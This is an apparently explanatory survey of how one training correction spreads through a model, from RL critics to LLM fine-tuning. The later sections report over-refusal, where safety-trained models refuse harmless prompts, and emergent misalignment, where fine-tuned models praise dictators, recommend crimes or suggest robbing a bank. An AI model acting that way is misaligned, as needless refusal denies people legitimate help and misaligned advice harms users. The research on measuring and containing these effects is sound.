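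Experience replay stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. St-Arnaud and colleagues say DQN uses it to break the correlations between consecutive steps. Replay also repeats each correction. The Atari systems drew 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so with uniform sampling each step was used about eight times on average before it left the memory. Each repetition spreads according to the current kernel, which may have changed since the person gave the correction.

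The same batches contain older experience from other places. If the robot has often driven down the ramp safely, replaying those trips can restore the ramp's value after a correction at the stairwell has lowered it. But the stored steps come from earlier policies, so replay also makes the data more off-policy.

### Small changes in value, large changes in behaviour

A change in value far too small to count as divergence can still alter what the robot does. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changes during training. In a typical DQN run on Atari, one update changed it in about 10% of states. The median guess among over 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, had been that such a change would take 1,000 updates.

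At that rate, the best action in an average state changes about a million times during training. The changes continued after the agents had stopped improving. In Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal, each update still changed the best action in about 5% of states.

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained copies of a successful agent on data from a fixed policy. Churn stayed high, even when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply only when they froze enough of the network that training could change only the weights in a sum of fixed features. They conclude that churn requires both a deep network, in which each update can affect every state, and noisy updates, for example from small batches. Bootstrapping can add to the noise but isn't necessary.

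Churn was lower when the best action led the runner-up by more. In the earlier example, Jiang and colleagues' margin method put "left" only 0.05 ahead of "forward". If unrelated updates raised "forward" relative to "left" by slightly more than that, the robot would head towards the stairs again. A larger margin would make the correction last longer.

Schaul and colleagues also found that churn helps agents explore. DQN normally takes occasional random actions, but in many games it learned well without them because its preferred actions kept changing. Performance collapsed in most games when the agent took no random actions and also chose its actions using a rarely refreshed copy of the network. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so agents need far less churn than DQN produces.

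They expect churn to favour actions whose values are close to the highest, which could be useful where some actions are deadly. The robot would try different ways around the stairwell but rarely choose "forward", as long as the correction has lowered the value of "forward" well below those of the alternatives.

### The chain effect

Many robots learn a policy and a critic separately, and each can then disturb the other. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, distinguish value churn, which is change in the critic's outputs outside the training batch, from policy churn, the equivalent change in the policy's actions. A correction at the stairwell could set off the following chain:

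1. The critic lowers "forward" at the stairwell. Through shared parameters, "forward" at the ramp also falls, from 0.6 to 0.4.
2. Turning back at the ramp is worth 0.5, so the next policy update trains the robot to turn back there. That update also changes the policy at an office doorway outside the batch, where the robot now turns back too. The critic still gives going in a value of 0.7 and turning back 0.2.
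3. The critic computes the target for the corridor outside the office from the action the policy now takes. At γ = 0.9, the target falls from 0.63 to 0.18. The corridor loses value, and the update that lowers it changes further values elsewhere.

In Q-learning, taking the maximum over actions would have protected the corridor's value, because going into the office is still the best action there. Here the target uses the action the policy chooses, so an error in the policy causes an error in the values. Tang and Berseth argue that such errors can accumulate and amplify each other throughout training.

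PPO, a widely used method for training policies, limits how far each update can change the policy, but it checks the limit only on states in the current batch. The policy can therefore change by more than the limit at other states, including ones it trained on earlier.

### Penalizing change outside the batch

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws an extra reference batch of states and penalizes changes there. For the critic, the loss becomes

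TD loss on the training batch + λ × average of (Q_now − Q_previous)² on the reference batch

Q_previous is computed with the network's parameters from one update earlier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CHAIN similarly penalizes changes in the policy's actions. It needs only a few extra lines of code, and a variant adjusts λ automatically.

Tang and Berseth tested this method with six algorithms, on 20 tasks where the agent learned by acting and on 8 fixed datasets. The method reduced churn and usually improved performance. With TD3 and SAC, penalizing policy churn often helped, while penalizing value churn helped only slightly, perhaps because these algorithms' target networks already reduce value churn. Most scores on the fixed datasets rose, but in one large maze the policy penalty lowered the score from 30 to 27.

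Enlarging PPO's networks increased policy churn. CHAIN made the larger networks much more effective on three simulated walking tasks, with six runs of each:

| Final score | Standard PPO | Four times wider | Four times wider, with CHAIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

None of these experiments involved human corrections. For a correction, the penalty's drawback is that it opposes every change outside the training batch, including the ones the person wants. Tang and Berseth note that it pushes the kernel between different inputs towards zero, which makes the network more like a lookup table. If the reference batch includes the stairwell upstairs, CHAIN will resist lowering that stairwell's value. A designer could leave similar stairwells out of the reference batch,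 but would first have to know how far the person meant the correction to spread.

### Letting the values settle first

Delaying changes to the policy used in the targets can also interrupt the chain. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) starts from the problem that a new policy may often visit states the old one rarely reached, where the critic is least accurate. After a correction, for example, the robot may switch to a side corridor whose value it has estimated mostly from other corridors.

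The usual precaution is to change the policy only a little at a time. But at γ = 0.99, guaranteeing improvement would mean shifting action probabilities by less than 0.25% in every state, and practical algorithms make much larger changes. Sandhu and Parr instead use two policies. One collects data and keeps changing, so the robot would start visiting the side corridor. The other supplies the next action in the critic's targets and stays fixed until the critic's values have nearly stopped changing or a time limit runs out.

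When applied to PPO, this method matched or improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks, while making much larger changes to the policy in the targets. It could give a correction time to spread through the critic before the targets start to depend on new behaviour. However, the test for when to switch measures only whether the values are stable. If the correction mistakenly lowered the ramp's value and the robot no longer goes there, that value can be stable but wrong.

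## How one fine-tuning example changes a language model's other answers

Suppose the delivery robot asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. At the top of the stairs the model writes "go forward", and a person changes this to "stop". Fine-tuning, or further training a trained model on a smaller set of examples, then adjusts the model's weights to fit the correction. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the correction also affects its answers to other prompts, much as a correction to a critic spreads through shared weights.

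A correction to a language model also spreads because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. When training makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely, and they may not be the ones the person wanted. A table of Q values does not allow this kind of spread, because its entries don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### Where language models keep their values

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the three stages of the standard method, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the language model learns to imitate good answers. A reward model then learns to score whole answers. In the last stage, PPO trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

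PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the final score from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. Each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as one step. Suppose the critic gives "The corridor is clear, so go" a value of 0.6, and the same text followed by "forward" a value of 0.1. With no reward until the end of the answer and γ = 1, the TD error at "forward" is −0.5, so PPO attributes much of the low score to that word. Bootstrapping can then lower the critic's values for the earlier text, just as it lowered the values along the corridor.

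Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor a critic. It treats the language model itself as a reward model, in which an answer's reward is

R(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO, and β is a constant. DPO puts this reward into the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, and adjusts the language model to fit people's choices. DPO doesn't estimate the value of a partial answer, so it doesn't bootstrap.

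Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers the model writes to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, they each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

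| Method | Source of the values | How a correction spreads over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on an edited answer | None | Shared parameters |
| Training a reward model | A network that scores whole answers | Shared parameters |
| PPO | A reward model and a critic | Bootstrapping and shared parameters |
| DPO | The language model's own probabilities | Shared parameters |
| GRPO | The average reward of a group of answers | Shared parameters, after every token gets the same advantage |

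By 2025, much of the published work on fine-tuning did not use a critic. Ren describes DPO on fixed datasets as increasingly popular for learning preferences. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls GRPO widely adopted for reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known model trained with GRPO. Companies publish few details of how they train their strongest models, so it is unclear how many still use a critic in 2026.

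### Current probabilities, kernel and training signal

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how one training step on one prompt changes the answers to another. They use log-probabilities, which are closer to zero for likelier answers. For a small step and answers of a single token,

change in log π(· | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

The training example is the prompt x_u with the answer y_u, x_o is the observed prompt, and η is the learning rate. The formula depends on how a language model computes probabilities. The model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

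G is the training signal, which determines how the loss pushes the scores at x_u. In SFT it equals the current probabilities minus the target. Suppose each answer is one token and, at the top of the stairs, the model gives "turn left" a probability of 0.70, "stop" 0.29 and "go forward" 0.01. Training on "stop" pushes its score up by 0.71 and pushes the other two down by 0.70 and 0.01. Once "stop" reaches a probability of 0.95, the upward push is only 0.05, so the signal shrinks as the model learns the example.

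K is the tangent kernel, here a matrix with an entry for each pair of tokens. It determines how strongly training on the stairs prompt affects the model's output on another prompt, such as one about a ramp.

A subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the current probabilities at x_o, from each token's own change. Suppose half of the push reaches the ramp, where "go forward" has a probability of 0.90, "turn left" 0.08 and "stop" 0.02. With η = 1, "stop" rises to only 0.03 there, and "go forward" rises to 0.91. A correction can therefore change log-probabilities considerably at another prompt and still hardly change what the model writes there, if the model was already confident.

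In a longer answer, every token of the training example affects every token of the observed answer, and the kernel depends on the text of both answers and on the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this by tracking only the first token.

Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, and their measurements support this for the models they used. Ren cautions that the analysis is less certain to be useful when training substantially changes a model's internal representations. The analysis also assumes training on recorded answers, so it does not apply directly to standard PPO.

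### How imitation changes similar answers

To test the analysis, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They took 5,000 questions from each of two public datasets in which every question has a preferred and a rejected answer. For 500 of those questions, they measured the probability each model assigned to various other answers after every 25 updates.

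| Answer to the question | Its probability during SFT on the preferred answer |
| --- | --- |
| The preferred answer | Rises throughout |
| A rewording of the preferred answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer to a different training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| A random sequence of words | Falls throughout |

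The probabilities of similar answers rise at first because the kernel passes on part of the upward push. Later the training signal fades, and they fall again because all probabilities must add up to 1. The kernel passes on almost none of the push to random words, so their probabilities fall from the start.

An edited answer usually resembles the original, so training on it may at first make the original mistake more likely too. If someone rewrites one sentence of a long answer and training stops after a few updates, the model could be more likely to repeat the old sentence than it was before training.

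After training, the model gave a higher probability to answering one question with the answer to an unrelated one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some kinds of hallucination (confident false statements) become more common after supervised fine-tuning. This is a hypothesis, since they measured the probability of the misplaced answers, not how often the models wrote them.

Training on one answer written by ChatGPT also raised the models' probabilities for other ChatGPT answers, even when a person would see little similarity in their meanings. A correction drafted with a chatbot's help might therefore spread to other text in that chatbot's style.

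### The squeezing effect

SFT trains the model only on answers it should give. DPO and GRPO also lower the probability of answers that people or programs have marked as bad, which has a side effect Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

Suppose training only pushes down "go forward" at the top of the stairs. With a step size of 1, each answer's score rises by its current probability, and the criticized answer's score also falls by 1. "Turn left" therefore gains 0.70, "stop" gains 0.29 and "go forward" loses 0.99. After the softmax, an answer becomes more likely only if its score rose by more than about 0.59 in this case. "Stop" gained only 0.29, so it becomes less likely even though nobody criticized it.

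| Training at the top of the stairs | "Turn left" | "Stop" | "Go forward" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| One step against "go forward" | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Three steps against "go forward" | 0.93 | 0.07 | Below 0.001 |
| One step against "turn left" | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.011 |
| One step towards "stop" | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.010 |
| One step towards "stop" and against "go forward" | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.002 |

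The person wanted "stop", but three training steps penalising "go forward" cut the probability of "stop" from 0.29 to 0.07. Nearly all the lost probability went to "turn left" because the model already favoured it. Penalising "turn left" instead has a milder effect because the probability it loses goes mainly to "stop".

Ren and Sutherland prove that a step of this kind always lowers the probability of the criticized answer and raises that of the most likely other answer. The effect on the remaining answers depends on the starting probabilities. They tend to lose more probability when the model strongly favours one answer, and when the criticized answer was already unlikely.

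In a small simulation with 50 possible answers, pushing down an answer whose probability was about 0.00001 made the most likely answer more likely and all the others less likely, including three that had been fairly likely. When all 50 started about equally likely, the probability taken from one answer spread evenly over the rest. Language models choose from tens of thousands of tokens and usually favour a few, so they are closer to the first case.

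### Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, DPO eventually made the preferred answers less likely, as other researchers had also found. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −100 to −120 while the rejected answer's falls from −100 to −160, the difference grows by 40 and the loss decreases.

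Under DPO, every answer Ren and Sutherland tracked lost probability, including rewordings of both answers and random words. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Preferred answers had gained less under SFT, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a sensible answer together. Ren and Sutherland think their rising probability may explain why models trained with DPO sometimes keep repeating the same phrase.

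Each preferred answer still gets an upward push from its own training example, which is usually stronger than the downward push from its rejected partner. But the other 4,999 rejected answers in the dataset each add a little squeezing, and Ren argues that together they can outweigh the upward push. The effect grows during training because the rejected answers become less likely. DPO weakens its push once a pair is well separated, but not enough to stop the decline in these experiments.

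One objection to this explanation is that the squeezing cancels out when a model gets one push up and an equal push down at the same point in the text. In the last row of the table above, "stop" rises to 0.53, as the person wanted. Ren accepts this but points out that two full answers soon diverge. If the preferred answer is "Stop at the stairs" and the rejected one is "Go forward to the stairs", the squeezing cancels only at the first word, because the push down on "forward" after "Go" is matched by no equal push up at that point.

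Ren tested this with a model that predicts each word from the one before it, using a vocabulary of 16 words and random sequences. Upward pushes alone made the predictions more even. Equal numbers of upward and downward pushes made the predictions more concentrated on a few words, even though the sequences contained no pattern to learn. An upward push raises only its target and similar words, while downward pushes in many different places all tend to raise the same few words.

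Squeezing is worst with off-policy data, which here means answers that people or other models wrote. The model being trained often gives these answers a low probability, and pushing down an unlikely answer squeezes the others most. PPO's loss avoids large pushes against answers that are already unlikely. DPO can also train on new answers from the model itself, which often works better, but someone or something then has to judge those answers, and that may bring back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove.

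A person who edits a chatbot's answer is correcting text the model wrote itself, which the model usually considered fairly probable. This should make edits safer than comparisons between answers other people wrote. The exception is a rare slip, such as "go forward" at a probability of 0.01, and these slips may be the very errors people choose to correct.

### Teaching the rejected answer first

Ren and Sutherland weaken the squeezing by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO as usual. Training on rejected answers seems counterintuitive, but it makes them more likely, and the squeezing is weaker when DPO pushes down answers that aren't already unlikely. In their experiments, other answers lost probability more slowly and the model's most likely tokens gained less.

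They compared this with the usual procedure on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Two AI judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the more helpful answer to each of about 1,000 test questions.

| Passes of DPO | Wins for the remedy, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wins for the remedy, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

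Before DPO, the remedy does slightly worse, as one would expect of a model just trained on bad answers. After DPO, it does better, though the size of the improvement differs between the two judge models. The comparison excluded answers that became repetitive, which the remedy also made less common, so it may understate the benefit. But both judges are old and fairly weak models, and no people took part in the evaluation.

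The remedy is risky when a rejected answer is dangerous rather than just worse. For the robot, it would mean first training the model to say "go forward" at the top of the stairs, then relying on DPO to undo that completely. Ren acknowledges the problem and suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead, or removing the sensitive parts of rejected answers before SFT.

### When a wrong answer is mostly right

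GRPO trains on the model's own recent answers, which should reduce squeezing, but Deng and colleagues found that its penalties can still hold down the probability of correct answers. They had small models answer mathematics questions eight times each and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured how much more likely the correct answers had become.

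Some correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. When the researchers repeated the test without penalizing the wrong answers, the likelihood of the correct ones usually rose much more, often several times as much.

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but counted eight odd ones instead of nine. GRPO gave every token of that answer the same penalty, including the correct steps, which also appeared in the right answers. Other answers had the right number in the wrong format and lost probability from beginning to end.

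The robot's language model could have the same problem. If it writes "The stairs are ahead and the mailroom is on the left, so go forward", only the last two words are wrong. GRPO would also make the accurate description less likely, whereas a good critic would assign most of the penalty to those two words.

When the penalties were dropped altogether, the correct training answers usually gained more probability than under ordinary GRPO, but the model did slightly worse on new questions. On five mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without penalties averaged 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. A larger gain in the probability of training answers is therefore not proof of better reasoning.

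Deng and colleagues' method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalizing each token in a wrong answer would lower the probability of the correct answers. The estimate combines the similarity of the model's internal states with the similarity of its prediction errors, comparing that token with tokens in the correct answers. NTHR reduces or removes the penalty only for tokens whose estimate is above a threshold.

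NTHR raised the average score of all four models tested, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, but the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved its average from 33.9% to 36.3%, but its score fell on two of the five tests. Practically all of its net gain came from a set of 40 competition problems, of which it solved five more.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools while they answer. It proves that correct answers gain less probability, or even lose it, when the wrong answers closely resemble them. Wrong answers to which the model already gave low probability also do more harm, much as in the squeezing effect. Generating fresh answers therefore does not completely solve the problem, because a model still occasionally produces unlikely ones.

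### Weaker penalties for unlikely answers

Instead of making rejected answers likelier before penalizing them, a designer can penalize the unlikely ones less. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, do this for models that answer questions about images. Their version of DPO multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ)

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is one half when ℓ equals the constant ℓ_floor, and τ sets how gradually the weight changes with ℓ. With ℓ_floor = −3 and τ = 1, a rejected answer that averages −1 per token keeps 88% of its weight, and one that averages −6 keeps 5%. An earlier SFT stage also keeps the model from putting too much probability on a few answers.

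Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model with 72 billion parameters, far larger than the ones Ren and Sutherland studied. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the model scored 89.6% with this method, compared with 84.9% with ordinary DPO and 86.9% with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the weighting. The scores show that the model answered better overall, but they don't show whether uncriticized answers kept their probability.

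Under this weighting, an unlikely bad answer counts as one the model has already learned to avoid. That is reasonable for a clumsy caption, but a robot that says "go forward" at one staircase in a hundred will still fall down the stairs. A weight of 5% would barely change the probability of that answer. Training only on "stop" does not quickly fix the problem either, because the probability that "stop" gains in the first step comes almost entirely from "turn left", and "go forward" stays at 0.01. In the worked example, the update that lowers "go forward" and raises "stop" is the one that pairs them at the same point in the text.

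## When a correction to a language model spreads too far, and how to contain it

A person can correct a language model with one sentence, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Although this correction is explicitly limited to those emails, a model that learns to follow it may also drop emojis from messages to friends.

### One sentence of feedback

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (*RLVF*, 2024) collected 100 pieces of feedback that each apply only in some contexts. They wrote half and generated the rest with GPT-4. The simplest way to apply such feedback is to put it in every prompt, with an instruction to follow it only where relevant. Another method is context distillation, which fine-tunes the model on answers that follow the feedback, so later prompts don't need to include it. With either method, models that followed the feedback well where it applied also tended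 to change their answers where it didn't.

Their own method, C3PO, first turns the feedback into three sets of prompts. In one example, the feedback asks the model to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanations.

| Prompts | Source | Example | Training target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-scope | GPT-4 | Write a basic Queue class in Python | An answer that follows the feedback |
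| Near-scope | GPT-4 | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | The model's original answer |
| Out-of-scope | An existing dataset | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | The model's original answer |

For each in-scope prompt, the model writes an answer and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives DPO a rejected and a preferred answer. The full loss is

DPO loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × SFT loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ × SFT loss (near-scope)

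The two SFT terms train the model to keep giving its old answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly they do so. Near-scope prompts resemble the corrected case but should keep their old answers, as with Mitchell and colleagues' second warship. For a robot told to stop at stairwells, these prompts might describe ramps and striped floors.

Stephan and colleagues tested the methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. The in-scope score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the average improvement in following the feedback on prompts where it applies. The other score is the average size of the change, in either direction, on prompts where the feedback doesn't apply, so 0 is ideal.

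| Method | In-scope improvement | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Context distillation that also trains on the old answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO followed the feedback somewhat less well than putting the feedback in the prompt did, but it changed other answers far less. Stephan and colleagues report a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, though the averages in the table show a larger drop, from 0.50 to 0.15. DPO on the in-scope prompts alone changed other answers about as much as prompting did, which shows how much C3PO's two SFT terms limit the spread.

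GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts and did most of the scoring, and the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned where GPT-4 placed the boundary, and the person who gave the feedback might place it elsewhere.

Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, which did worse. On out-of-scope prompts, they trained the model to match its old probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only keeping its old answers likely. The model then followed the feedback much less on prompts where it applied.

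They also learned separate weight changes for two pieces of feedback and added them together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed each piece of feedback about as well as a model with only that weight change, and its other answers changed no more. This small test suggests that a few contained corrections can coexist.

### Refusals that spread to harmless questions

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a running Python program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reproduces the problem by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but the three models refused between 21% and 34% of the 250 prompts in the XSTest test set that sound harmful but aren't.

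The paper's explanation starts from Ren and Sutherland's decomposition of influence. The kernel between harmful and harmless-sounding prompts stayed high and fairly constant throughout refusal training, so each update that made refusal more likely for a harmful prompt also made it more likely for its harmless neighbours. Even for ordinary prompts, such as one asking what happens when a hurricane forms, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

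The proposed remedy, DCR, lowers the kernel between the two groups before refusal training begins. It takes 250 harmless-sounding and 500 harmful prompts and looks at their activations, the numbers the network computes internally, at a middle layer. A contrastive loss pulls prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, with the strongest push on pairs that are hardest to separate. Layers after the middle one stay frozen. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that

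‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small remainder

where h(x) is the activations for prompt x at that layer, Q is a matrix that weights them, and c is a constant. Moving the groups apart lowers the right-hand side, and with it the limit on how strongly training on one prompt can affect the other. Ordinary refusal training follows.

| Model | Harmless-sounding prompts answered, without and with DCR | Safe responses to harmful prompts, without and with DCR |
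| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% and 88% | 72% and 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72% and 88% | 95% and 94% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 82% and 92% | 93% and 91% |

The first column of results averages four test sets and leaves out XSTest because DCR trains on its prompts. Adding those prompts directly to the fine-tuning data helped less, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's average only from 72% to 78%. Another method, which adjusts refusal directions in the activations, matched DCR's 88% on that model. But a judge model picked that method's answers over the ordinary fine-tuned model's only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for DCR's.

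DCR also lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 56% to 51% on one set of science questions and from 45% to 39% on another.

Before the main training starts, DCR changes which inputs share features, instead of increasing or decreasing sharing across all inputs. A similar step for the robot would need labelled examples of both stairwells and ramps.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmless prompts that sound harmful resemble the training data, but Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects with no obvious connection to that data. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

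The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws alone therefore don't explain it, and the apparent intent behind them seems to matter.

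Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

Models differ in how susceptible they are. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs each. Only two became misaligned in both runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. But Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including one with only 1 billion parameters.

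### How many examples it takes

These rates come from training on thousands of bad examples, so they are a poor guide to what a single edited answer would do. Experiments with fewer examples help, although none measured a model's answers after training on just one.

Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Training on only 1% of the examples (59) caused little misalignment, but training on 5% (295) caused about as much as the full set. The smaller sets also meant fewer updates, about 4 and 18 compared with 369. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of updates the same, the 59 most influential examples produced most of the full effect, and the 59 least influential produced hardly any. A few corrections may therefore spread much further when training repeats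 them many times than when it uses them once.

The researchers estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient for misaligned answers, much as the tangent kernel compares two inputs. Dropping the most influential 20% of examples lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while dropping the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Dropping 20% at random made little difference. The most influential examples varied between models, so an engineer can't fully rely on a ranking from another model.

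Wang and colleagues seem to have needed far more bad data, probably because the rest of each training set consisted of correct answers that counteracted it. In sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model that had trained on 6,000 insecure ones. This is encouraging for anyone who can mix a correction with plenty of good data.

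Stopping training early can also limit spread while preserving most of what the model learns about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came after 8 of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples. However, a copy could already be slightly more misaligned without the difference being significant, and the method was less reliable when they trained on medical data.

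Nadaf measured how far the first fine-tuning update to a model with 14 billion parameters would shift probability from good answers to misaligned ones on unrelated questions. Insecure code caused a larger shift than the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift the two had in common. An update on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code did. So one update seems to affect unrelated answers mostly in ways that any fine-tuning would, and only slightly because of what is wrong with the example.

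In this model's written answers, the educational control did not produce less misalignment than the insecure code. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

### Why unrelated answers change

One explanation is that the model already contains representations of bad characters. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters and became more active in the misaligned models. Boosting it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They reason that strengthening such a character lowers the training loss by making bad advice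 about cars more probable, but also strengthens the character's other habits.

How far a correction spreads would then depend on which behaviours the model associates with one another. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can create such associations. After that training, fine-tuning on one behaviour also brings out another that belongs to the same character, which the documents alone had not done.

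*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds some regularity in this kind of spread. How often a persona's behaviour appears in one subject predicts how often it appears in another, and the relationship is nearly linear after a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. The choice of layers to train also affects how far the behaviour spreads.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less misaligned the further a test prompt was from the average training prompt. They measured this distance for 822 test prompts using the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told models to act evil, misalignment had no consistent relationship with distance.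 They reject the idea of a general evil persona.

This looks like the familiar spread to similar inputs. The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the best result. But the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

They also found that the same content produced much less misalignment when written as code than when written as advice. In one model trained on bad medical advice, suppressing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Suppressing a direction taken from insecure-code training raised the rate to 15.3%, so different datasets don't always cause misalignment in the same way.

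The two explanations are partly compatible. Prompts close to the training data might activate a shared persona more easily, and in Nadaf's experiments the misalignment rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. But Li and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the model simply switches from a good character to an evil one.

### Blocking the persona during training

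Nadaf tested the persona explanation by removing persona-related directions from the activations during fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf ran the original model on the same answers with two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The main differences for four subjects, including code and medicine, lay in similar directions, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

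These shared directions form the persona subspace. At several layers, each pass through the network during fine-tuning then replaced the activations h with

h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. This removes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers with nothing removed |
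| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona subspace, from the activations | 0.0% | 27.7% |
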